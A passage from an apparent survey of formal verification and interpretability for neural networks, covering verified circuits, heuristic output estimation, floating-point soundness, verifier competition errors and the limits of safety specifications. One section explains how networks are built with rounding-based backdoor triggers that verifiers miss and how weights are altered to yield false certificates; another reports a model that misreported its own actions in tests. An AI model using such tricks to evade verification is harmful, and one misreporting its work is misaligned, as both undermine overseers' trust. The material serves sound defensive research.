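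All these explanations required a person to study one kind of task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to automate the process. A crosscoder is a second network trained to describe the activations in many layers of a model as combinations of a few features from a shared list. If ε is the error of that description at one layer, the error at the next is at most

K·ε + t,

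where K is the most that the layer can amplify a change and t is the new error that the layer introduces. If K is 2 and t is 0.1 at every layer, the bound exceeds 100 after ten layers.

Much of the difficulty comes from interactions between features, because applying a ReLU to a sum differs from applying it to each feature and then adding. The proposed proof approximates each neuron using only its strongest feature. In a small story-writing model, that feature accounted for 30% of the total feature strength at an average neuron. Changing how the crosscoder was trained raised this to 60%, and it still described the activations almost as accurately. The method gives meaningful bounds for single ReLU layers, but the bound for the whole model is still vacuous.

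### Circuits with a guarantee

Network verifiers can also check explanations. In interpretability research, a circuit is a part of a network that is thought to produce a particular behaviour. Researchers usually test a circuit by replacing the activations outside it with constants, such as zeros, and comparing the circuit's outputs with the full network's on a sample of inputs. A circuit may pass this test and still give a different output from the network on an input very close to one in the sample.

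In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) connect the full network and a copy of the circuit to the same input. The verifier α,β-CROWN then tries to prove that their outputs differ by at most a chosen tolerance for every image within ε of a given one. A greedy search starts with the whole network and removes one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the proof still succeeds.

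They applied this to small vision networks of the kind used in VNN-COMP. The components were single neurons in the networks for handwritten digits and convolutional filters in the networks for other images. The table compares the results with those from the same search using sampled inputs. The sampling search took less than a second.

| Images | Average circuit size, sampled | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the region | Average circuit size, verified | Time per verified circuit |
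|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 min |
| Handwritten digits | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 min |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 min |
| Runway images | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 min |

The verified circuits are only slightly larger, and all hold throughout the region. A second version of the test lets the activations outside the circuit take any values they could have on a region of images. Proving that a circuit holds for all these values took up to 90 minutes on average for the CIFAR-10 network.

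Hadad and colleagues also study what it means for a circuit to be minimal. Suppose a circuit combines x₂, x₁ and a second copy of x₁ using exclusive or, so that the two copies cancel. Removing either copy alone changes the output, but removing both leaves it unchanged. Testing single removals would therefore make all three components look necessary. The greedy search avoids this problem if adding components to a valid circuit never makes it invalid. They prove that this holds for certain combinations of their two guarantees.

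The proof shows that the circuit and the network agree near the chosen images, but not what the circuit computes or whether its answers are correct. Verifying a network together with a copy of part of it is at least as hard as verifying the network alone, so this method does not yet scale to large models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* tries to certify attention mechanisms directly, but demonstrates the method's use in pruning (removing components) only on a synthetic model with 1,218 parameters.

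A formal minimal explanation identifies part of the input instead of part of the network. For an image, it is a set of pixels that, if held fixed, guarantees the same classification under any permitted change to the other pixels. The set is minimal if removing any pixel from it breaks the guarantee. Finding such a set is slow because changing either of two pixels alone may not affect the class while changing both does, so testing each pixel separately cannot show that both can be left out of the set.

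*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh et al., 2026) uses linear bounds to release many pixels at once. Suppose the correct class leads by at least 1.0 when all pixels are fixed, and releasing three pixels could reduce this lead by at most 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5. The first two can be released safely because their total is 0.9, but the total for all three is 1.4, which exceeds the guaranteed lead. The paper reports the first explanations of this kind for a ResNet on CIFAR-10. Loose bounds can leave more pixels fixed than necessary, but those pixels still guarantee the classification.

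### Presuming independence

Heuristic arguments do not provide worst-case guarantees. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, proposed them as a way to reason about networks when no short proof exists. Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu set out the idea in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022). An estimator starts by treating quantities as independent, then corrects its estimate when given an argument that two of them are related.

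Suppose a harmful request succeeds only if two safety filters both miss it, and each misses 1% of such requests. If the misses are independent, both filters miss 0.01% of requests. Now suppose we learn that 1% of the requests are in a rare language, and that each filter misses half of those. The rare language then accounts for half of each filter's misses. If the misses are independent within each language group, both filters miss 25% of the rare-language requests, which is 0.25% of all requests. The other requests add only about 0.0025%. The corrected estimate is about 0.25%, or 25 times the original.

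The new estimate still assumes independence within each group. If the filters miss exactly the same requests in the rare language, the true figure is at least 0.5%. A proof that uses only the two individual failure rates cannot guarantee a figure below 1%, because both filters might miss exactly the same requests.

Mathematicians have long reasoned like this. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) cites an argument by Erdős and Ulam for Fermat's last theorem, and *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) cites one by Terence Tao for the ABC conjecture in number theory. Fermat's theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. For n = 4, m pairs (a, b) have m as their larger number, and about one in 4m³ numbers near m⁴ is a fourth power. If we treat each sum as a random number of that size, we expect roughly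 1/(4m²) solutions for each m. If a computer has found no solutions for m up to 1,000, the expected number of remaining solutions is about 0.00025.

That is a reason to believe the theorem for fourth powers, but it is not a proof. The argument derives its estimate from facts about powers, whereas sampling would use the results for some numbers to predict the results for others. There are no accepted rules yet for deciding which arguments of this kind are valid. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations* proposes one requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

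### Estimating the output of a wide network

According to the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, the group reorganised its work in 2025 around the concrete goal of predicting a network's outputs better than random sampling can. It conjectures that any quantity we can estimate by sampling can be estimated at least as well from the network's structure. *Competing with sampling* notes that an explanation of that structure could be as large and unreadable as the network itself, because an algorithm, rather than a person, would use it.

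Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, achieved this goal for simple networks with random weights. The algorithm takes the weights of one network and estimates that network's average output over normally distributed inputs. It does this by tracking statistics called cumulants, without running the network on any input. The first-order cumulants are the means of the neurons' values, the second-order ones are their variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure departures from a normal distribution.

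1. The algorithm starts with the known cumulants of the input.
2. At each matrix multiplication, it calculates how the weights combine the cumulants.
3. At each ReLU layer, it approximates the effect of the ReLUs with a series and drops the small terms.
4. After the last layer, it reports the mean.

For example, suppose two neurons each compute max(0, z), where z has a standard normal distribution, and a neuron in the next layer applies a ReLU to the difference between their outputs. If their inputs are independent, the difference has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.83. Treating it as normal gives an average of 0.33 after the ReLU. The true average is 0.28, and higher cumulants help correct this error. If the weights show that both neurons have the same input, the difference is always 0, and an estimate that includes the covariance between the neurons correctly gives 0.

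The tables of cumulants grow quickly. A layer of 256 neurons has 16.8 million third-order entries, but Wu and colleagues store them in compressed form. They prove that, for a fixed depth and a sufficiently small target error, the running time of their best algorithm grows more slowly than that of sampling by a factor equal to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments use ReLUs.

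In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions were more accurate than sampling at computing budgets that spanned seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. However, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that their running time was often longer, because nobody had seriously optimised them for the hardware.

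The results for rare outputs, which random samples usually miss, are more relevant to safety. With about as much arithmetic as sampling N inputs, the new method sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N with a relative error below 30%.

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton had earlier tested low-probability estimation on small language models. Their most accurate method, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce a rare output, then corrects the estimate for the bias this search introduces. Methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activations were less accurate, but *Low probability estimation*, a talk on that work, reports that they still beat ordinary sampling.

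The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a longer-term plan to estimate a model's probability of catastrophic failure and train the model to reduce that estimate. Ordinary training may never include an example of a rare disaster, in which case it would not directly train the model to avoid one. In a first demonstration, Wu and colleagues used only their estimates to train a small network to imitate another. The method worked, but no better than ordinary training.

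### Correlations that nobody has noticed

Heuristic estimates are tractable because an estimator can ignore every relationship that nobody has pointed out, whereas a proof must rule out the harmful ones. But without a proof's guarantee, the estimate may be too high or too low by any amount, and unlike a statistical certificate, it has no stated probability of being wrong.

Fermat's theorem also shows how the method can fail when the calculation leaves out the reasons that solutions don't exist. For cubes, the same calculation gives about 1/(3m) expected solutions for each m. These add up to infinity, so the method predicts infinitely many solutions, but Euler proved in the eighteenth century that there are none.

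Checking every pair of quantities can miss relationships that involve three or more. Suppose two features of a network are independent and each is on half the time, and a third is on exactly when the first two match. Any two of the three are independent, so all the pairwise correlations are zero. An estimator that uses only those correlations gives a probability of 1/8 that all three are on, but the true probability is 1/4. Checking groups of three would reveal the relationship, but larger groups soon become too numerous to check, since a layer of 256 neurons has about 2.8 × 10^17 groups of ten.

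Random weights rarely produce strong relationships of this kind, but training can. For example, a network trained to misbehave only when ten particular features occur together depends on one. The Alignment Research Center hopes that its methods will eventually catch deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training but has goals that would later lead it to behave differently, but the correlations that matter most for catching it may be among the hardest to find.

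The Alignment Research Center says that its current algorithm depends on the weights being random, and that particular higher-order relationships can matter much more in a trained network. It proposes giving the estimator "advice" about which relationships to track and updating that advice after every training step. Every network starts with random weights, so the estimator could in principle follow each relationship as it forms, but nobody has yet shown how to update the advice.

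## When a proof does not hold for the deployed network

Verifiers usually prove theorems about networks that compute with real numbers. Computers run those networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds almost every result to a fixed number of digits. A theorem that is true of the real-number network can therefore be false of the program that runs. The verifier also rounds, and it may have bugs.

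### How rounding can change a decision

A 32-bit floating-point number keeps 24 binary digits, so just above 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 it can represent only even whole numbers. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 changes nothing, because the computer rounds 16,777,217 back down. The order of addition therefore matters:

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0, but (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1.

Suppose this sum is a classifier's score for "stop", and its score for "go" is 0.5. The classifier answers "go" if it adds in the first order and "stop" if it adds in the second. With real numbers the sum is 1 in either order, so a proof that uses real arithmetic would correctly conclude "stop", but that conclusion would be false for the program that adds in the first order.

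Few networks contain numbers that large, but tiny errors also matter near a decision boundary. In 64-bit arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 equals 0.6000000000000001 if the computer adds from left to right, and 0.6 if it adds the last two numbers first. A car that brakes when this sum exceeds 0.6 would brake only in the first case.

Programmers rarely choose the order in which numbers are added. A GPU divides a long sum among many threads, and the order can depend on the chip, the software library and the number of inputs in a batch. It can also change from one run to the next. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) therefore treats a deployed network as having a set of possible outputs for each input. The paper calls a verifier practically sound if its proofs hold for every output in that set. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic doesn't make it practically sound,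 because the deployed network still rounds.

### Networks built to deceive a verifier

Two papers from 2021 showed that numerical errors can make a verifier certify a network that has counterexamples. According to Szász and colleagues, Jia and Rinard's attack relied on a difference in precision between the verifier and the deployed network, while Zombori and colleagues exploited errors in the mixed-integer solver inside some verifiers and devised a way to build a hidden backdoor into an existing network.

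Szász and colleagues used the same construction for backdoors that respond to the computer on which the network runs. One of their triggers is a neuron that computes, in 64-bit arithmetic,

1 + 1 + … + 1 + 2⁵³ − 2⁵³,

with 512 ones. Adding from left to right gives 512, the exact answer. If the computer starts with 2⁵³, it rounds away each 1 in turn and ends with 0. The network classifies normally when this neuron gives a positive number and misclassifies when it gives 0.

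They put five such triggers into copies of a digit classifier with 98.11% accuracy. When a trigger was active, accuracy fell to 0.11%. For one trigger, processing ten images at a time instead of one deactivated the backdoor on a GPU but activated it on a CPU with a different software library.

Ten verifier set-ups then checked these networks on 100 images. All ten missed both the trigger with 512 ones and a trigger that detects a precision different from the verifier's. Six also missed an easier ordering trigger. The precision trigger worked as designed, but the 512-ones trigger never went off in the eight environments that Szász and colleagues tried, so for that one they showed only that the verifiers could not rule out the bad behaviour.

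Interval bounds are safe if the verifier adds numbers in the same order and at the same precision as the deployed network. If the order is unknown, the verifier must use an order that produces the most extreme result. Szász and colleagues prove that simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, don't always find such an order, and they suspect that finding one is NP-hard.

### Rounding in ordinary networks

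Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for false certificates in networks that nobody had tampered with. The certificates came from a formally verified program by Tobler and colleagues that computes in exact fractions. Like the Lipschitz method described earlier, the program issues a certificate only when the gap between class scores exceeds L·ε, the most that an input change of size ε can move that gap.

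L usually overestimates the network's sensitivity, but the excess doesn't always absorb the rounding error. Murray found 30 false certificates for each of three image classifiers, then stopped searching. The certified distances in these cases were only about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, whereas Tobler and colleagues had evaluated the same networks at distances of 0.141 to 0.3. At those larger distances, a search among ordinary images with 8-bit pixels found no counterexamples.

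An attacker who controls the weights can cause a certifier to issue false certificates. Murray added one million to the output of every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier, then subtracted the effect in the output layer. With real numbers, the two steps cancel almost perfectly. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so the small differences that distinguish the digits suffer large rounding errors. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images at a distance of 0.3, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. The same change produced at least 204 false certificates for a clothing classifier and 370 for a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs (7.9% of those issued).

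This suggests that rounding seldom matters at useful distances for a developer who trained the network, although a failed search is weak evidence. A company that buys a network has more reason to worry, because neither the network's accuracy nor its certificates would reveal the change.

### Wrong answers in the verification competition

A bug in the verifier can also produce a false proof, and ordinary benchmarks reveal the error only if some tool finds a counterexample. The α,β-CROWN team designed SoundnessBench to catch these errors even when no tool does. The 2025 version had 50 problems on a small synthetic network. Each had a planted counterexample that standard attacks struggle to find, so any proof a verifier reported was false.

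α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, though its developers had also built the test. NeuralSAT found 30 and claimed 12 proofs. CORA found none and claimed 18. Under the competition's main scoring rule, Kaulen and colleagues list these 30 false proofs with no penalty, and the two tools earned points for them.

The organisers checked each counterexample by running it on their own machine, and accepted it only if the output violated the specification exactly. Some counterexamples that had worked on the machine that found them failed on another because of rounding, which the organisers had not noticed in earlier years. They therefore published a second set of results, in which an output could fall short of a violation by up to one in a million and still count.

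The second rule exposed many more wrong answers. NeuralSAT's total rose by exactly 12 and CORA's by exactly 18, and these additions are almost certainly the SoundnessBench cases. The table covers the main track and includes the 2026 counts, which use a different set of problems and a third rule. A dash means the tool did not compete.

| Tool | Incorrect, 2025, exact rule | Incorrect, 2025, with tolerance | Incorrect, 2026 |
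|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Agate | – | – | 955 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 14 |
| ACT | – | – | 10 |

The tolerance mattered especially for tools that don't claim full soundness. On SafeNLP, SobolBox got credit for 795 proofs out of 1,080 problems under the exact rule, while α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples to 647, so at least 362 problems had both a credited proof and a reported counterexample. NNV, which has a mode with only probabilistic guarantees, came first on CIFAR-100 under the exact rule with 190 claimed proofs. Under the other rule, 19 of the same answers counted as wrong and its score there fell to zero.

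These counts include missing and invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate, an early prototype, accounts for most of the 2026 total. Its developer traced invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that writes them out.

A tolerance can also lead the organisers to penalise a correct proof. In the two-neuron example, y never exceeds 2 and equals 2 when both inputs are 1, so a verifier that proves y ≤ 2 is right. With a tolerance of one in a million, the organisers would still accept those inputs as a counterexample, and the verifier would lose 150 points.

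Ladner and colleagues describe the compromise adopted for 2026. The input must now meet the specification exactly, and the organisers run it on a CPU with fixed software versions. If the output violates the specification exactly, the counterexample overturns any proof of the same property. If the output falls short of a violation by up to 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample gets full points, but tools that claimed a proof are not penalised. Two contradictory answers can therefore both earn full points, even if the proof is false. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that their reference program also rounds, so the verdict in these close cases still depends on one implementation.

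SoundnessBench also changed. Its description no longer states that every problem has a counterexample, and five tools each reported proofs of 14 of the 60 problems, so some of the new specifications are probably true. α,β-CROWN's one incorrect result in 2026 came from this benchmark.

### Bounds that allow for rounding

The most direct remedy is to add the largest possible rounding error to every bound. If a computer adds n numbers and rounds each addition to the nearest available value, the error is at most about

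n·u·(|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |aₙ|),

where u is 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit numbers and 2⁻⁵³ for 64-bit numbers. This holds for any order of addition. For the trigger with 512 ones, it allows an error of slightly over 1,000, so the verifier would have to consider a result of 0 and would not overlook the backdoor.

Allowing for rounding error makes the bounds looser. For a neuron that adds 1,000 terms of average size 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, the formula allows an error of up to 0.06. The real error is usually far smaller, but later layers can amplify this allowance like any other uncertainty.

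Murray limits this loss by handling the rounding separately. The network in floating point has no Lipschitz constant, because rounding can move its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray keeps the constant L of the real-number network and adds a term D, so that in outline the check becomes

gap > L·ε + D.

D bounds how much rounding can change the comparison, both at the certified input and at every other input within ε. Suppose L is 2 and ε is 0.3, so the original check requires a gap of more than 0.6. If the gap is 0.7 and D is 0.00001, the certificate still holds. The attack that adds a million makes the rounding errors about a million times larger, so D would be around 10 and the certifier would not issue a certificate.

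This check rejects every certificate that Murray had shown to be false. It takes milliseconds per input on an ordinary processor, and Murray ran it on all 500,000 test cases in the HIGGS physics data set. It certifies almost as many inputs as the check without D, except on CIFAR-10, where the drop is larger. Running the network at higher precision before deployment reduces D and recovers most of the certificates lost on CIFAR-10.

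Murray compares the method with ERAN, the only other public verifier known to be sound for floating-point networks of this size. In 32-bit arithmetic, ERAN's GPU version certified almost nothing on four of the five image classifiers because of its allowance for rounding. It was also more than ten times slower. PyRAT allows for rounding on CPUs but not on GPUs, which it uses for large networks.

Developers can instead change the deployed network to use fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number as a whole multiple of a fixed step. Adding these numbers is exact as long as no result is too large to store, so the order of additions doesn't matter, and a verifier only has to bound the rounding error from multiplications. A developer who needs floating point can keep the hardware, library and order of operations constant and verify that configuration. This makes the network somewhat slower,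 and each software update may require a new proof.

### Proof logs

A verifier with sound rounding bounds can still give a wrong verdict if it has a bug. If the verifier writes a proof log, a separate and much simpler program can check each verdict, as a proof kernel does for a theorem prover.

For a ReLU network, the log can list the cases into which the verifier split the problem and a short calculation for each. In the two-neuron example, the specification was y ≤ 2.5, and in the first case h₁ is off. The log would give multipliers for these inequalities:

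- 1 × (y ≤ 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 1)
- 0.5 × (x₁ ≤ 1)
- 0.5 × (−x₂ ≤ 1)

Adding the scaled inequalities gives y ≤ 2, which contradicts y > 2.5. The checker multiplies, adds and confirms the contradiction, then does the same for the other cases. It also checks that the cases cover every input and that each inequality follows from the network's weights. Farkas's lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities is contradictory. Methods such as β-CROWN already compute similar multipliers to get their bounds.

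The size of the log depends mainly on the number of cases. The Reluplex proofs for 41 collision-avoidance networks took about 1.5 million splits. If each case needs 1,000 multipliers of 8 bytes, the logs would be about 12 gigabytes, or 300 megabytes per network. Each network has about 13,000 parameters, so going through the weights once per case would take roughly 20 billion multiplications. That would take seconds in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, compared with 110 hours for the original search. A trustworthy checker would use exact fractions and take much longer. These rough estimates leave out the ranges of individual neurons. A verifier that recalculates those ranges in every case has to record a justification for each one, which could make the log many times larger.

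Researchers have been developing proof logs for network verifiers since at least 2022, when Isac and colleagues published a method. The competition still requires a tool to supply evidence only for a counterexample, not for a proof, whereas the software-verification competition requires evidence for both. Kaulen and colleagues called requiring proof logs a long-term goal in 2025, and Ladner and colleagues repeated this in 2026.

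If a verifier's proof log passes an exact check, users don't have to trust that the verifier is free of bugs and rounding errors. But the proof still applies to the network as computed with real numbers, unless its inequalities allow for the deployed network's rounding.

### Certifiers verified in a theorem prover

Another way to remove bugs is to prove the certifier correct once, instead of checking each of its verdicts. This suits Lipschitz certification because the program is short. It multiplies matrices to bound the Lipschitz constant L and compares a few numbers for each input. A verifier that uses branch and bound, GPU code and a commercial solver would be far harder to prove correct.

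Proving the certifier correct also avoids the size limits of verifying each network inside an interactive theorem prover, where the largest examples had a few hundred neurons. The theorem covers every network the certifier accepts, and only the calculation grows with the network. That calculation can still be slow, because Tobler and colleagues bound L by repeatedly multiplying matrices in exact fractions, whose numerators and denominators get longer at every step. Murray does the same calculation in 64-bit arithmetic, which is orders of magnitude faster, keeps track of the rounding error, and proves that the result is never too small.

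The certifier by Tobler and colleagues produced the false certificates described above even though it had no bug. Its theorem assumes that the network runs in real arithmetic, as they point out.

Murray's version removes that assumption, but the certifier that produced its results is a separate Python program that nobody has proved correct. Rocq checked only the mathematical theory, starting from a few axioms about matrices. Murray developed both the theory and the program with the help of Claude Code and ChatGPT. Rocq's kernel checks the proofs, which left Murray to check the definitions, axioms and theorem statements, but the Python code has no comparable safeguard.

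The method currently covers networks of fully connected layers with ReLUs. The theory also allows other activation functions, but only if a computer can evaluate them without rounding, which excludes smooth ones such as the sigmoid. The theory assumes that the hardware rounds every operation to the nearest available number, but some systems replace extremely small results with zero. Murray has extended the theory to these systems on paper, but not yet in Rocq.

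## Properties that cannot yet be written as formulas

A verifier can check a property only if someone can write it in a form the verifier can process. Better engineering can fix rounding errors and verifier bugs, and a faster computer can finish some proofs that now run out of time, but neither removes this requirement.

### What "does not deceive" leaves undefined

Suppose a network's output y must stay below 5 whenever its two inputs lie between 0 and 1. The input set is a square, the predicate is y < 5, and the weights define the network exactly. A complete verifier with unlimited time would determine whether this property holds, however large the network was.

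Suppose an assistant must not deceive its users. The set of possible conversations can be defined formally, for example as every string of up to 1,000 tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10^5,000 such strings, an enormous but finite number. But whether an answer is honest also depends on the state of the world. "Yes, the bridge is open" may be true on Monday and false on Tuesday, in reply to the same question. The input set therefore has to pair each conversation with a state of the world, and nobody has a formal description of those states.

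The predicate is harder still. To deceive someone is roughly to try to make them believe something false. A formula for this needs terms for what the assistant takes to be true, what the user will come to believe, and whether the assistant was aiming at that belief. A false statement can be an honest mistake. A true one can mislead, as when an assistant opens one file out of ten and reports "I checked the files". To work out what the user ends up believing, the verifier also needs a world model, a formal description of how the relevant part of the world behaves. In symbols, the problem is now

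for all (w, x) in S: P(w, x, f(x)),

where w is the state of the world. An infinitely fast computer could print the assistant's answer to each of the 10^5,000 strings, but without S and P it could not mark the deceptive ones.

Some narrower requirements can be written as formulas. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report on GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that OpenAI decided not to release in September 2026. In tests, the model did not always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. Ordinary software can log every action, so a specification could require every action the assistant reports to appear in the log. If the assistant fills in a form with fixed fields, a short program can compare the form with the log, and a symbolic prover can verify that program. If the assistant instead writes "I've sorted out the invoice",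 in practice another learned model would have to translate the sentence into log entries, and the proof would depend on that translation being correct.

### Specifying the whole system instead

Nobody can define a pedestrian as a formula over pixels, but an engineer can sometimes write a requirement for a detector without that definition. A car with automatic emergency braking should stop before it hits anything, and that requirement involves only positions and speeds. A car that travels at 15 m/s, reacts in half a second and brakes at 7.5 m/s² covers 7.5 + 15 = 22.5 metres before it stops. The detector must therefore report any stationary object in the car's path before the car is within 22.5 metres of it, whether or not the object is a pedestrian.

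This removes the word "pedestrian", but the verifier still needs a description of the images the camera produces when an object stands 22.5 metres away. A colour camera with 1,000 by 600 pixels can produce 256^1,800,000 different images, a number with about 4.3 million digits. Nearly all of them look like static. The specification has to include the ones that occur on roads, and a formula for those is as hard to write as the formula for a pedestrian.

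Other drivers also have to appear in the world model. If the model lets them do anything, one of them can always swerve into the car, and no controller satisfies the specification. If the model gives probabilities for what they do, someone has to estimate them from data that may not match how people drive in the next city.

As a compromise, an algorithm can work out which assumptions would make the specification true, for example that the car ahead never brakes harder than 8 m/s². A monitor then checks those assumptions on the road. Researchers have shown that this is feasible in simple cases. The monitor can only check what the sensors measure, and it detects a broken assumption only after it has been broken, so the car also needs a fallback that is still safe at that point.

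In machine learning, labelled examples are often the only specification. A set of 50,000 labelled photographs specifies the right answer only for those photographs. Specification mining algorithms can infer a general rule from the examples, but the rule may be wrong where examples are sparse. A verifier that proves a system follows the rule cannot detect that the rule itself is wrong.

### Letting a network supply the specification

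Two benchmarks in the network-verification competition use learned representations to define their input sets. The first is SafeNLP, where the input set is a 30-dimensional box B around a language model's representations of one sentence and its variations. If g is the small classifier and c the right class, a successful proof establishes that

for all v in B: g(v) = c.

A user would want g(E(s)) = c for every sentence s with the same meaning as the original, where g is the classifier and E is the language model that turns sentences into points. The proof guarantees this only if E places all those sentences inside B, and nobody has proved that it does.

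The box also contains points that match no sentence, since it has infinitely many points and there are only finitely many sentences of any given length. Real variations may also occupy only a tiny part of it. If the box is scaled so that every side runs from 0 to 1, and real variations stay near the diagonal, with no two of the 30 coordinates more than 0.1 apart, the region containing them fills only about 3 × 10⁻²⁸ of the box. The verifier has to check the rest too, and a counterexample there may correspond to nothing anyone could type. We therefore can't tell from the competition's verdicts how many of the SafeNLP counterexamples a real user could trigger.

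The box can also contain a sentence with a different meaning. People who ask "Am I talking to the right person?" usually aren't asking whether they're talking to a robot, as they would be with "Am I talking to a person?" If E places both sentences in the box, the proof guarantees that the classifier treats both as questions about robots.

The second benchmark, cGAN, uses an image generator that turns five numbers into a picture of a vehicle on a road. One number is the requested distance to the vehicle, and the other four control the rest of the scene. A second network takes the picture and estimates the distance to the vehicle, and the specification requires this estimate to be close to the requested distance.

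A proof covers every picture that the generator can make from the permitted numbers. Pictures made from five numbers form at most a five-dimensional surface in a space with one dimension per pixel value, so a real photograph almost never lies exactly on it. The generator may never have learned to draw fog or a car on a trailer. The two networks can also agree and both be wrong. If both treat a small vehicle as a distant one, the wrong distance for a picture of a very small car nearby still satisfies the specification.

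A developer could try to extend such a proof to real photographs by first proving that the decision stays the same for every image within a distance δ of a generated one. They would then draw real photographs at random and check whether each lies within δ of a generated image that shows the same distance to the vehicle. If 3,000 photographs all pass, then with 95% confidence at least 99.9% of photographs from that source would pass. The resulting certificate is statistical, although it relies on a deductive proof. Choosing δ is difficult because few real photographs will pass if it is small, and the robustness proof will probably fail if it is large.

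### Proving safety relative to a world model

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed in 2023 that powerful AI systems should run only on hardware and software with proofs of safety. A year later, David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a general framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three parts, which Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, lists as a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier has to prove that the system satisfies the specification in the world model. Where the model includes chance, a natural form for the theorem is

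for all w in W: the probability of harm, starting from w, is at most ε.

The control certificates described earlier do this for systems with a few state variables. Advocates want to do the same for much larger parts of the world. AI systems would propose actions, designs or programs, and a small checker would verify the proofs. Their examples include DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens and AI chips that stop working outside an agreed place or after an agreed time.

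The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme called Safeguarded AI to build the tools for this. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the programme has £59 million and now aims to have fleets of AI agents model and verify critical computer systems and the physical systems those computers control. One part of the programme is developing languages in which people, and later AI systems, can write world models, specifications and proof certificates.

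Mirco Giacobbe leads one of the active projects, on supermartingale certificates, which are similar to barrier functions but apply to systems with random disturbances. A simple version is a non-negative function whose expected value never rises from one step to the next. If the function starts at 1 and is at least 100 in every unsafe state, the system has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching an unsafe state. This bound depends on the assumed noise model.

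ARIA also planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit to develop the machine-learning side, but ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* now lists that part as cancelled. In ARIA (2025), the programme's leadership explains that it had come to expect ordinary frontier models to have many of the required abilities soon. It also thought the selection would probably end without a winner.

As the programme's new director, Ammann has since revised its thesis in *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA says the core mission is unchanged and the first applications will probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics. Both fields suit formal proof unusually well because people designed the programs and circuits and already have exact descriptions of them. A world model of a chip still omits details such as heat and manufacturing defects, but it is far closer to complete than any model of a city or a cell.

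### Objections to the programme, and the replies

A proof covers only a model of the physical system, and much of what goes wrong may lie outside that model. NASA engineers used formal verification on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The verification addressed bugs in the code, but not parachute failures or defective transistors. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the failure risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

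Omohundro replies that the physics of everyday life is known. Quantum theory and general relativity together cover everything outside extreme conditions such as black holes, and each branch of engineering has its own models that agree with them. Some researchers are already translating parts of chemical physics into Lean.

Engineers rarely derive their models from the basic laws of physics. They use approximations fitted to measurements, with different ones for optical fibres and friction. They then add safety margins to cover what the approximations miss. A proof can start from such a model if it states the measured values, such as the strength of a beam, as assumptions. The resulting certificate is still useful, but it is weaker than a guarantee about the world because it depends on those measurements, much as the seL4 proof depends on assumptions about hardware.

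Some proposals would require proof that whatever a DNA synthesiser makes is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds objects that this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since nobody knows what all the DNA in a human body does. One of the most advanced cell simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell with two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated, and a virus may take years to cause harm.

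Defenders answer that the property can be much narrower. Suppose a machine must refuse any order containing a stretch of 50 letters that differs in at most three places from an entry on a list of dangerous sequences. Each entry then excludes 540,376 stretches, and a prover can verify that the screening software catches all of them. This specification concerns only strings, so it doesn't require simulating a body. It doesn't cover a dangerous sequence that nobody has put on the list, which is where a biological model would matter most.

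The same divide appears in pure software. Proving that a program resists attack requires a description of that program, but proving that it can never harm any other system would also require a description of every server it might reach, including each server's bugs. A harmless-looking series of requests might trigger an unknown bug in an old database server on the internet.

Ruling out a threat such as persuasion by a chatbot seems to require a model of the people the chatbot talks to. Even an accurate model needs data about its starting state. In 2024, researchers finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes.

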